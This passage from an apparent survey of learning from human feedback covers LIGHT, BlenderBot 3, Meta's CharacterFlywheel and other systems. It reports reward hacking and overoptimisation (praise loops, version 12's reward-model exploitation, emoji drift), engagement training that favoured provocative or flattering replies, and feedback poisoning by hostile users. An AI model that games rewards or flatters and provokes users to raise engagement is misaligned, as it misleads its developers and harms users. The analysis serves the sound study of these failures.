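If picking up the duck raises U from 0 to 0.8, the solver gets a reward of 0.8. If it then drops the duck and U returns to 0, it gets a reward of -0.8. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck therefore adds no net reward, as long as the reward model scores the two events consistently, which largely removes the praise-collecting loop. The team also tried training a model to predict the marks and using its predictions as rewards. That agent improved on pure imitation but did significantly worse than the one trained on changes in value.

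For reinforcement learning, the team replayed recordings of setters while the solver acted freely. The recorded setters could not react, so the solver could not learn from asking a clarifying question. Even so, the trained solver succeeded in 89% of new live episodes, which was 92% or 93% of the human success rate (Abramson and colleagues give both figures). On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent. It also outperformed an imitation agent more than twice its size. By contrast, agents trained on programmed rewards for six such tests did well on those tests but badly with people.

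The team also ran the complete loop twice on one task, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had raters mark them, and trained a new agent. They then collected 66,000 episodes with that agent, updated the reward model and trained again. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people on the team's test. This is direct evidence that a flywheel of action-level ratings can work, at least for two rounds on a narrow task with a visible goal.

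The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving objects. Abramson and colleagues also warn that marks for local progress can make an agent short-sighted. If raters usually mark an action as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach a later goal. In a strategy game, for example, a player may have to give up a city to save an army, and a rater who sees only the loss would mark the move as an error.

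### LLM agents since 2025

Few published LLM agents learn directly from people's scores for single steps. Airbnb's system comes close, since its support workers compared individual replies. For agents that do long tasks, developers more often ask people for corrections or use another model for scoring.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance used corrections to train an agent that operates computers and plays browser games. At each decision point, the model proposes actions along with its reasoning, and an annotator either accepts one or replaces it with a better thought and action. ByteDance then fine-tunes the model on the results. An acceptance works like a good rating, while a replacement is more useful than a bad rating because it includes the right answer. Because the latest model makes the proposals, annotators correct the mistakes it currently makes. The agent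 reached about 60% of human-level performance across 15 games, but its training also included reinforcement learning based mainly on final results, so this performance can't be attributed to the annotators' choices alone.

Rating steps carefully takes a lot of time. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators at NVIDIA's contractor labelled every step of computer agents' work on 305 tasks, including whether the step made progress towards the current subgoal. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours, or over four minutes each, and were used to evaluate agents rather than train them. Two annotators working independently agreed well on progress, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.869 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This agreement suggests that people can judge single steps reliably, but these annotators had training, written guidelines and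 a reviewer, and a player in the middle of a match probably has none of these.

Some developers avoid the expense of rating each step by judging only whole runs. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) criticises step labels as subjective and says that checking only final success or failure costs 10 to 100 times less. But a run's result is a poor guide to its individual steps. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) found bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, so giving every step the verdict of its run would mislabel those actions.

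In *PRO-CUA* (2026), a model rather than a person rates each proposed action, giving it 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. The training method, GRPO, samples several actions for the same situation and compares each one's rating with the group's average. If two of eight actions are acceptable, the average is 0.25, so those two get +0.75 and the rest get −0.25, before scaling. If all eight are acceptable, each gets zero and the policy doesn't change. This resembles COACH's treatment of a mastered move, except that the algorithm, not the trainer, subtracts the expected score. Human players could supply these ratings only if the game showed them several alternative actions.

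LLM agents can also learn from verbal feedback, which would have helped the people who tried to send Sophie hints. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines shoppers' actions with the directions they give in conversation. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a model with access to the correct solution reviews every step a customer-service agent takes. When a step is wrong, the model states the error in one sentence and gives the right action.

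Models are still unreliable judges of progress when they aren't given a correct solution. On the *OSWorld-Pro* tasks, the best LLM judge scored 94.3 out of 100 at recognising when a step completed a subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6. At recognising whether a step made progress, it scored 74.7, while people scored 94.1. A developer with a limited budget for human ratings could therefore use a model to check for completed subgoals and have people rate the steps in between.

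## LIGHT: three rounds of retraining from a role-playing game

*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek et al., 2020) describes a feedback loop at Facebook AI Research that needed no ratings from players. It ran in LIGHT, a text game in which players talk with agents in a medieval fantasy world. The team trained the agents on what players wrote, compared versions by how often players kept playing, and put the retrained agents back into the game. Unlike CivAgent's developers, the team completed the loop and published the results.

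### The mini-game

Each episode pairs a player with an agent. Each plays a character with a name and a backstory and writes six messages. The player's only goal is to act in character. The agents were retrieval models, which pick the most suitable reply from a fixed list, so the team could check the list for offensive language in advance.

The game rated the player instead of the agent. A second model ranked each of the player's messages against a large set of stock replies by how well it fitted the character and the conversation. Messages in the top 100 earned four stars, those in the top 1,000 three, those in the top 2,000 two, and the rest one. Stars counted towards badges and a leaderboard. Because the model scored messages by how likely they were, a witty but unexpected reply could earn only one star.

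At the end of an episode, the player could take the same character to a new place, stay and meet someone new, start again with new characters, or quit. The continue rate is the share of episodes after which players chose to go on.

When they entered the game, players agreed that the team could use their conversations and release them publicly for research. Under the terms, they were not to share personal information. The released data contain only their messages.

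### Three rounds

The first agents learned only from about 111,000 messages that paid workers had written in an earlier project. For the second round, the team added 50,982 messages from players, and for the third, another 180,010. In the test, the agents had to pick from 20 replies the one a person had actually written, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

| Round | Accuracy on the game's conversations | Accuracy on paid workers' conversations |
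|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.61% | 87.12% |
| 2 | 84.60% | 87.65% |
| 3 | 87.63% | 87.72% |

Errors on the game's own test fell by a third, but accuracy on the workers' conversations hardly changed. So the agents mainly got better at predicting how this game's players write. The team also took the test conversations from the same period as most of the third round's training data, and kept only complete episodes in which the player earned at least nine stars.

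The improvement with live players was smaller. During the second round of collection, the team randomly assigned different versions of the agent to episodes. Adding players' messages to the training data raised the continue rate by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7). Shuster and colleagues give no continue rates for the third-round agents, so the evidence from players' behaviour covers only one retraining.

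A gain of this size speeds up the flywheel slightly. If players decide independently after each episode, the average number of episodes per visit is

1 / (1 − continue rate)

A continue rate of 72% gives 3.57 episodes, and 73.3% gives 3.75. Each player the team recruits would then supply about 5% more data.

### Players compared with paid workers

The team collected messages from 13,188 players, compared with 1,052 workers in the earlier project. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) add in *Dialogue in the Wild*, the published version of the paper, that the game ran on Facebook Messenger and that they advertised it to people interested in role-playing and online games. They counted only the cost of advertising, which per message was about a fifth of the cost of using workers.

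That figure overstates the saving, because it covers all 462,000 messages and the agents wrote half of them. Each message written by a player cost about two-fifths as much as one written by a worker. Players' messages were also shorter, averaging 11.9 words to the workers' 18.3, so the saving per word was even smaller.

Players' messages were more useful for training than workers' messages, at least for this game. With equal numbers of examples, a model trained on players' messages reached 83.59% on the game's validation set (conversations held back for tuning), compared with 80.63% for one trained on workers' messages. Reaching 80.63% with players' messages cost less than an eighth as much as with workers' messages. An equal mix of the two did better than either alone, reaching 87.2%.

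The two groups also wrote about different things. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as workers did, "quest" 5.4 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, and they wrote less about harvests and farms. An agent trained on the players' messages will pick up both their slang and their taste for action. Whether that is an improvement depends on who will use the agent.

### Copying people's replies

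The team used only the players' messages as examples to imitate, because an engaged player's messages can be useful even when the agent's are poor. If an agent playing a blacksmith suddenly claims to be king, the claim is a bad example, but a player who stays in character and mocks the smith's ambition has still written a good reply.

To test this choice, the team trained one model on players' replies and another on the agents' replies. On the game's validation set, the first scored 86.05% and the second 73.96%. On workers' conversations, they scored 82.32% and 77.56%, respectively. The test favours the first model because the correct answer is always something a person wrote. The results are good evidence that training on human replies helps a model predict what people write, but the team didn't test whether players preferred talking to that model.

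This method only works when both sides play similar roles. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later general-purpose chatbot trained partly on LIGHT players' messages. It points out that people often treat a chatbot as an assistant, so a model that copied their messages would learn to make requests instead of answering them. CivAgent's setting is closer to LIGHT's, because players and agents both negotiate as rulers.

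Second, the training data contain no direct record of the agent's mistakes. If a dull reply makes a player quit, there is no next message to learn from. The continue rate falls, but it doesn't show which reply made the player quit.

### Removing low-scoring episodes

The team also tested whether the stars could identify bad training data. They trained models on 10,000 messages at each score level, together with all the workers' data, and accuracy rose steadily with the score. But removing the lowest-scoring episodes made the model worse. Accuracy fell from 87.06% to 86.69% without episodes that had fewer than six stars, which were unfinished, and to 85.38% without those that had fewer than nine.

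Low-scoring episodes were thus less useful for training than high-scoring ones, but still useful. The filter may also have removed good but unusual replies, since likely replies earned more stars. Developers who filter ratings or conversations should therefore compare the resulting model with one trained on all the data.

### Fewer mistakes, but more boring

The team used models with 90 million and 622 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both tiny by current standards. The larger model did better on automatic tests but, surprisingly, lowered the continue rate by 3.2 points (±0.7) across the versions the team compared.

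To find out why, the team paid workers to hold conversations of the same length with one model of each size, flag problems in the model's messages and give an overall score. The last row of the table shows how the same two models did with players.

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted itself | 3.9% of messages | 3.0% |
| Mistook its character or location | 9.1% | 5.3% |
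| Went off topic | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Was repetitive or boring | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Average overall score | 3.67 | 3.69 |
| Continue rate among players | 73.6% | 70.6% |

The larger model made fewer mistakes of every kind, but its replies were boring two and a half times as often and were two words shorter on average. If boring messages occur independently, a player would see at least one in 28% of six-message episodes with the larger model and 12% with the smaller one. Shuster and colleagues suggest that players can overlook a mistake if the conversation is still fun, but have little reason to stay if it is dull. Paid workers have a reason to finish even a dull conversation.

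The near-tie in overall scores is weak evidence that people liked the models equally. It comes from only 88 conversations with one model and 91 with the other. If scores had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.3 points, far more than the observed difference of 0.02. The question also combined how much fun the worker had with whether they would have a similar conversation again.

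Mistake counts favored the larger model, the continue rate favored the smaller, and the overall score did not clearly favor either. For LIGHT, the smaller model was the better choice because the loop depended on unpaid players staying. Fewer mistakes might matter more for an ally in a strategy game that has to remember who is at war with whom. The specific flags were the most informative ratings because they showed a trade-off that the overall score hid. It makes sense to use the continue rate to find out whether players prefer one version, and specific questions to find out why.

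Like other behavioural signals, the continue rate is plentiful but hard to interpret, because it depends on more than the agent. When the team expanded the menu from one way of continuing to three, the rate rose by 3.3 points (±1.6) with the same model, more than twice the gain from retraining. The team therefore compared only versions that ran during the same period.

### Training an agent to keep people talking

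Training for continued use is riskier than measuring it. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this with conversations from the public release of BlenderBot. They trained a model to predict whether the user would answer a given reply, had the chatbot generate 20 candidate replies, and selected the one with the highest predicted chance of an answer.

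Human judges did not prefer the selected replies to the original chatbot's. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because provoking people is one way to get an answer. Selecting replies that drew a joyful answer of at least five words worked better. Judges preferred those replies by 9.5 points, and only 8.5% were controversial.

Pang and colleagues' results may not transfer exactly to LIGHT, because they looked at the next message and LIGHT's continue rate concerns the next episode. LIGHT's team also partly avoided the problem by using the continue rate only to compare agents, not to train them. But a developer who keeps choosing the version with the highest continue rate could still end up selecting provocative agents.

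### Hostile and unreliable feedback from the public

LIGHT's approach did not carry over to an open chatbot. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website where American adults could talk to it and give each reply a thumbs up or down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classed 26% of 227,637 conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Paid annotators judged 45.5% of the users' messages in those conversations to be good, compared with 75.4% in the others.

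Training on all the users' messages, as LIGHT's team had done, made Xu and colleagues' chatbot worse on both of their measures. They think LIGHT's players behaved better partly because the game gave them a role and a score for playing it well. Publicity probably mattered too. A small trial with users recruited through advertisements had produced far fewer hostile conversations than the public launch, which drew press coverage. Nobody has compared the two designs with the same audience, so it is unclear how much the role-playing helped.

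The votes were also unreliable. Annotators judged 90% of the liked replies to be good, but also 83% of the replies without a vote and 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. Hostile users did not necessarily vote dishonestly, though, since annotators approved 81% of the replies that users liked in adversarial conversations.

Xu and colleagues got good results once they stopped assuming the votes were reliable. They trained a reward model on safety data, paid annotations and the public's votes, used it to label the chatbot's replies as good or bad, and retrained the chatbot on those labels. After three rounds, annotators judged 94.4% of its replies to be good, up from 85.3%. The share of replies that users of the live site liked rose from 2.12% to 3.47%.

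Another defence is to filter out unreliable raters as well as suspicious ratings. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. When half the users gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate of a model trained on the labels rose from 4% to 31%. The team then trained models on part of the data and checked the remaining labels against the models' predictions. Removing users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, and then the remaining suspicious labels, cut the error rate to 12%. With only honest users, the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it also removed correct labels. No method tested improved on ordinary training when hostile users submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe.

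Newer models have the same problem. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's prompts and votes can change a feedback-trained model's answers to all users. *WildReward* (2026) reports that correct refusals fare poorly, as they did with Meta's hearts, because users often react badly to them.

Filtering can also help far more than it did in LIGHT. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its replies in response to users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Without a quality filter, the model gained 2.5 points on a test based on real users' conversations and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. With the filter, it gained 23.4 and 17.7 points. The results probably differ from LIGHT's because the filters removed different things. LIGHT's filter removed replies that people had written in character,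 while Jin and colleagues removed rewrites that their reward model scored below the original reply, along with other low-quality examples.

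## Meta's CharacterFlywheel: fifteen model versions trained on user feedback

A later project at Meta gave users' votes a smaller role. Between March 2024 and March 2025, the company trained fifteen versions of a model for AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which is the most fully documented loop of this kind. Developers of game agents can learn from it how to collect ratings and how training on them goes wrong. However, because its raters judged chat replies rather than game moves, it offers no evidence on whether people can judge strategy.

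The situations come from users' conversations, and most of the ratings come from trained annotators. Randomised tests on users show whether a new version is better, which the team defined as more engaging and measured by how often and how much people used the characters.

### From users' chats to a new version

Each round starts with recent chats. Filters remove private and unsafe content, and a program groups similar prompts and drops near-duplicates. The team then adjusts the mix so that opening turns make up at least 10% of the sample, because first impressions matter. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations.

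Annotators rate this material in two ways. In static annotation, they read a finished conversation and judge the last reply. In interactive annotation, they chat with the character and judge each reply as it arrives. They answer questions about a reply, rank two replies by how engaging they are, or rewrite a poor one. Most of the questions changed over time, but annotators always judged whether the model had refused a harmless request and whether it had used a stock phrase. In a separate task, annotators mildly provoke the character to see whether it keeps to its description.

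The team trains two reward models on the resulting preference pairs. One scores each reply separately, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and its scores guide the training. The other compares two replies and picks the better one. The team uses both to compare versions, since when a reply exploits an error in one reward model, the other may still rate it correctly.

Meta then applies rejection sampling to recent user prompts and keeps the best reply to each only if it reaches a minimum score. Some of the replies come from models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained alongside the 70-billion-parameter model it deployed. The smaller model can therefore learn from the larger ones without Meta having to run them for users.

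The team fine-tunes the openly released Llama 3.1 70B on the selected replies and on data for safety, image generation and known faults. It then makes urgent fixes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Next, it runs reinforcement learning on fixed conversation histories. This step improves only the next reply, so it does not penalise a reply that scores well but spoils the conversation later.

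Finally, the team runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one.

### How Meta measured engagement

The two measures are

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total activity in the group / number of users with any activity

Nie and colleagues do not define activity exactly, but they give daily participation and the number of messages sent as examples. They report each result as a lift, the percentage difference between the new version's average and the old one's. If the average user chatted on one day out of seven, a breadth lift of 8.8% would raise that to 1.09 days.

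Depth leaves out inactive people, so it can fall when a new version attracts casual users. Suppose ten users send 20 messages each, so depth is 20. A new version keeps all ten just as active and also attracts two people who send two messages each. The total rises to 204 messages, but depth falls to 17. Depth therefore needs to be read together with breadth.

### Eight versions tested on the public

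The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and the table shows the other eight. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. User traffic means prompts from the public, and internal traffic means chats by annotators and other testers working for Meta.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, user traffic | Reward model, internal traffic |
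|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

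The headline result is that seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Breadth fell in version 8 and depth fell in version 12, so each measure rose in seven versions, but only six versions improved on both. In four of those six (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were larger than the margin of error.

Some of this improvement came from new image features rather than better training on ratings. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model and accounts for that version's entire gain. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unasked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for its gain. The later versions are better evidence that the feedback loop works, although the team also changed its data and methods between them.

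If every lift was measured against the previous version and lasted, the eight lifts would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Whether they lasted is unknown because each test ran for only a week. The team's chart shows engagement rising over the period, but the paper says that model updates were not the only cause.

The characters also kept to their descriptions more consistently. An LLM judge found violations in 26.6% of version 2's replies and 5.8% of version 8's. But the training weakened other skills. On a standard programming test, version 7 scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for Meta's general-purpose 70B model.

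### Version 12 and overoptimisation

Version 12 had the highest reward model win rate of any update on user traffic, with its replies scoring higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Yet breadth did not change, and depth fell by 2.9%. An influx of casual users is unlikely to explain the drop, since breadth was flat. People who used the characters seem to have used them less.

This is overoptimisation. A reward model's score for a reply is partly the reply's quality and partly the model's error. Training searches for high scores, and it finds overrated replies as well as good ones. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves,

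expected gain in quality = gain in score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If a reward model's errors have the same variance as reply quality, a reply that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better. Reward models are less accurate on replies unlike those annotators have rated. If the error variance there is nine times the quality variance, the expected improvement falls to 0.2 points. So as training moves the policy further from familiar replies, each extra point of reward reflects a smaller gain in quality.

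Random errors only reduce the benefit of training. A version gets worse only if the errors favour something users dislike. Nie and colleagues suggest emojis as one cause, saying that emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 and fell after the team changed its guidelines and data. Their published figures do not show the spike. In one test, emojis appeared in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's. It is therefore still unclear what went wrong in version 12.

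A warning sign did appear on prompts from internal traffic, where version 12's replies scored higher only 43.7% of the time. This suggests that training had fitted the model to patterns specific to one set of conversations. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a red flag. It also adopted a ceiling of 65% for the reward model's preference, with 60% as the ideal.

The ceiling makes sense as a limit on how far the policy may move before annotators have rated its new replies, even though developers normally want the highest score possible. However, the evidence for 65% is thin. Version 11 scored 66.5% on user traffic and did very well. Version 14 scored 68.1% and had the largest breadth gain of all, although the paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit. The gap between the two kinds of traffic better distinguishes the failed version 12, where it was 27 points,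 from the others, where it was at most 11. Still, one failure is too little evidence to set a threshold for either measure.

Milder signs of inflated scores appeared before the launch. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred each new version to the last between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's figures for the same updates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. The paper reports no such human comparisons after the launch, when the team had A/B tests to rely on. A comparison might have caught the problem with version 12 before its release, but distinguishing 52% from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 2,400 judgements.

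### Why annotators gave the main signal

Meta tested five signals from the behaviour of its millions of users: writing again within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. For each signal, it trained a model to predict whether a reply would draw that reaction. It kept two, writing again and thumbs-up, but only as extra scores when ranking replies for rejection sampling. It decided against using any of the five as a reward in reinforcement learning.

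Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are biased in four ways. Users seldom upvote a clarifying question but do upvote the answer that follows, so a model trained on these votes would favour long answers over useful questions. Many upvotes come at the end of a chat, when users are saying thanks or good night, which can teach a model to flatter. The balance of positive and negative votes also differs between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a model can predict the vote from the topic alone, regardless of the reply. Finally, users who are already happy tend to upvote whatever comes next.

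Annotator ratings avoid much of this because the team chooses what annotators see. The team can show them two replies to the same message, which holds the topic and the earlier mood constant, and ask them about the clarifying question itself.

Meta's chatbot trained on users' heart reactions shows the problems the CharacterFlywheel team was avoiding. It learned to say needless goodbyes because people often leave a heart as they sign off, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. But Han and colleagues, who built it, argue that relying on annotators also has a drawback, because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may approve of responses users don't want. CharacterFlywheel addresses both problems by using annotators' judgments to guide training and users' behaviour to test whether the training worked.

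The two retained signals do not protect against overoptimisation either. In a small study, their scores rose along with the main reward model's from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently did not show that version 12 was a regression.

Another Meta team, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), trained a model to predict whether someone would return to an AI assistant within six hours of a session. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, they used its scores to forecast 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests. The raw score pointed firmly in the wrong direction in 31 comparisons, all between assistants from different tiers of capability. A corrected score, which included the tier and other facts known before the test, got none of the 113 backwards. A model of user behaviour can thus forecast the effects of small changes fairly well but still mislead when the new agent is a different sort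 of model from the one whose chats it was trained on.

### Three annotators for each pair

Trained annotators disagree too, especially on subjective questions such as which reply is more engaging. To see how much this matters, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of replies in a sample of user traffic. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three people agreed, all three judgements of every pair, and one randomly chosen judgement of each pair.

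| Training data | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

These figures are for the model that scores each reply separately. The choice of training data hardly affected the results. Training clearly helped on the test of unanimous pairs, but most of the improvement disappeared on the test of single judgements.

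Label noise explains a good part of this. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy is a will appear to score

e + a × (1 − 2e)

With 30% of labels wrong, the measured gain is only 40% of the true gain, so a four-point improvement looks like 1.6 points, which is easy to miss in a small test. The unanimous pairs are probably also easier because their two replies differ more, so 71% likely overstates how well the model does on typical pairs.

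The result suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should collect one judgement per pair for training, on as many pairs as possible, and save repeated judgements for the test set. A game studio could collect one player rating per decision for training and have several people rate each of a few hundred decisions for testing. Unanimous ratings aren't always reliable, though, since three people who guess will all agree a quarter of the time. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the annotators' shared taste matched the users'.

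### Reward models go out of date

CharacterFlywheel also provides unusually clear evidence of how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. The team tested each reward model on batches of ratings collected before and after its training. The table shows how often the September 2024 reward model agreed with the annotators.

| Batch of ratings | Finished chats | Live chats |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (in its training data) | 72.5% | 60.8% |
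| October 2024 | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| November 2024 | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| December 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% |

Within a month, the model judged live chats no better than chance. Its accuracy dropped at once and then stayed level, which a slow change in taste would not produce. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. New versions of the chatbot produce new kinds of replies, and the questions put to annotators also changed, so either could be responsible.

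The remedy was to keep adding data. The December model, trained on all four batches, agreed with annotators on 74.2% of the December pairs from finished chats and on 74.2% of the September ones. Adding new ratings did not reduce the model's agreement with the old ones, though it did not raise it much either. The team credits this to changing its guidelines as little as possible. If the definition of "engaging" had changed every month, the batches would have contradicted one another.

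Prompts also become less useful as the model changes. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from chats with the latest version and one on prompts from chats with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. That is a large effect compared with the gains from whole new versions, and it required no extra ratings. Conversations with an old version contain that version's habits and users' reactions to them, so they are poor training material for a model that talks differently. The same would apply to a strategy agent trained on positions that resulted from its predecessor's mistakes.

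### Length, emojis and other shortcuts

If annotators slightly prefer longer replies, a reward model can learn to score length instead of quality. The team therefore discards preference pairs whose replies differ too much in length or emoji count. It also tracks such features in the preferred and rejected replies, in the data from rejection sampling and in the model's output after each stage of training. Over the project, average reply length fell from about 52 tokens (pieces of words) to 45, avoiding the usual drift towards longer answers.

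Fixing the reward model is not enough. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from replies before scoring, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The increase came from the conversation history, because language models imitate the style of earlier turns and training amplified this tendency. The team now cleans up the prompts too.

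The way training prompts are chosen can also introduce bias. The team first selected for difficulty by picking the prompts with the lowest average reward. But long conversations tend to get lower scores whatever their quality, and role-play and romantic chats are often long, so this method picked such chats four times too often. The team switched to prompts on which the scores of several replies varied widely. On these prompts, the model can already produce a good reply but does not do so reliably.

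The model often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Extra preference pairs and targeted training examples cut these failures from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. A bias like this can go unnoticed in an average over all users because it harms only one group.

### Does engagement measure what users value?

The whole loop depends on engagement being a worthwhile target. Meta's case for it is partly practical. A randomised test on real users is hard to game, and it caught a failure that the reward model had scored very highly. The case also rests on a view about people, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "People use stuff that's valuable for them." He argued that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user finds it valuable,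 the user is usually right. He added that many people want more connection than they have, and that AI companions could supply some of it.

This argument has some merit, because people choose to chat with AI characters, and a researcher needs a good reason to overrule millions of users. Patel replied with the familiar reason that people who spend hours on TikTok might not say they are happy about it.

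The best evidence on the question comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B, the model CharacterFlywheel started from, to make it warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. In a randomised trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five variants for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

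After the first conversation, participants rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because participants tired of the warm variants and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm variants more helpful. The warm variants made participants sadder about parting from the AI and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

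The lead shrank by about 0.36 points per session. Five weekday chats, roughly the number that fit into one of Meta's seven-day tests, would have reduced it only from 11 points to 9.6. A test of that length would miss about four-fifths of the decline that Kirk and colleagues observed over the month. They also found that moderate warmth was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, so a developer who optimized for engagement would choose the setting that people found hardest to give up.

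The trial is a limited test of Meta's approach because its participants talked on a schedule and rated how engaging the AI was, whereas Meta counted voluntary use. The warm variants brought no health benefit, but they did no measurable harm either. The trial found that early appeal overstates lasting appeal, but not that engaging characters are bad for people.

Voluntary use is also a flawed measure of quality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long as it otherwise did. These were extreme cases, and the pattern is only a correlation, but anyone judging by message count would have considered those chats successes.

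Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but their published results include no measure of well-being and no survey of users. The A/B tests are good evidence that people used most of the new versions more during the first week, but the loop collected no data that could show whether they valued the extra time. Meta could find out by keeping a small group on an older version for a month or more, then asking that group and users of the newer version whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

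*Position* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, in which users say whether they want an AI to carry out a task, think with them or challenge them. The equivalent for a game agent would be to ask players whether they want a ruthless opponent or a relaxed game, since two players who each quit after one match may have very different complaints.

### NVIDIA's employee assistant

NVIDIA used a simpler kind of feedback for NVInfo AI, an assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as holidays and company policy. According to *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, users gave 729 thumbs-ups and 495 thumbs-downs in about three months. Users asked about 2,000 questions a week, so that is roughly one vote per 20 questions.

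Engineers searched the complaints for faults they could diagnose and did not use the thumbs ratings as a reward. In one case, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA's Canadian staff get, and the assistant sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policy. Such routing errors accounted for 26 of the 495 complaints, and misworded search queries for an estimated 3%.

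For routing, the team fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on corrected examples. It matched the 96% accuracy of the old 70-billion-parameter model and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. The feedback thus helped make the assistant faster and cheaper to run, but not more accurate at routing. For the search queries, the engineers picked four errors and had an LLM generate 5,000 similar examples. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the test examples came from the same generated set, so the gain on real questions is unknown.

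More than 91% of the complaints fell outside both categories, and the paper does not report whether users complained less afterwards. Still, the loop had an advantage over Meta's. A question about vacation days has a right answer, so an engineer can check whether a thumbs-down was deserved. In a strategy game, an engineer can identify some bad decisions from the rules and the saved position, but others are a matter of judgement.

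## Hanabi: rating an AI partner after repeated games

Researchers can check ratings against a clearer standard in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A third wrongly played card ends the game. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25.

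Partners share the score, so unlike CivAgent's rivals, they have no reason to want the agent to fail. They also can't chat, so an agent can't win them over with conversation. If ratings measured only how much an agent helps the team, they should follow the score closely. However, a team can score well even when one partner's moves make no sense to the other.

### Similar scores, different ratings

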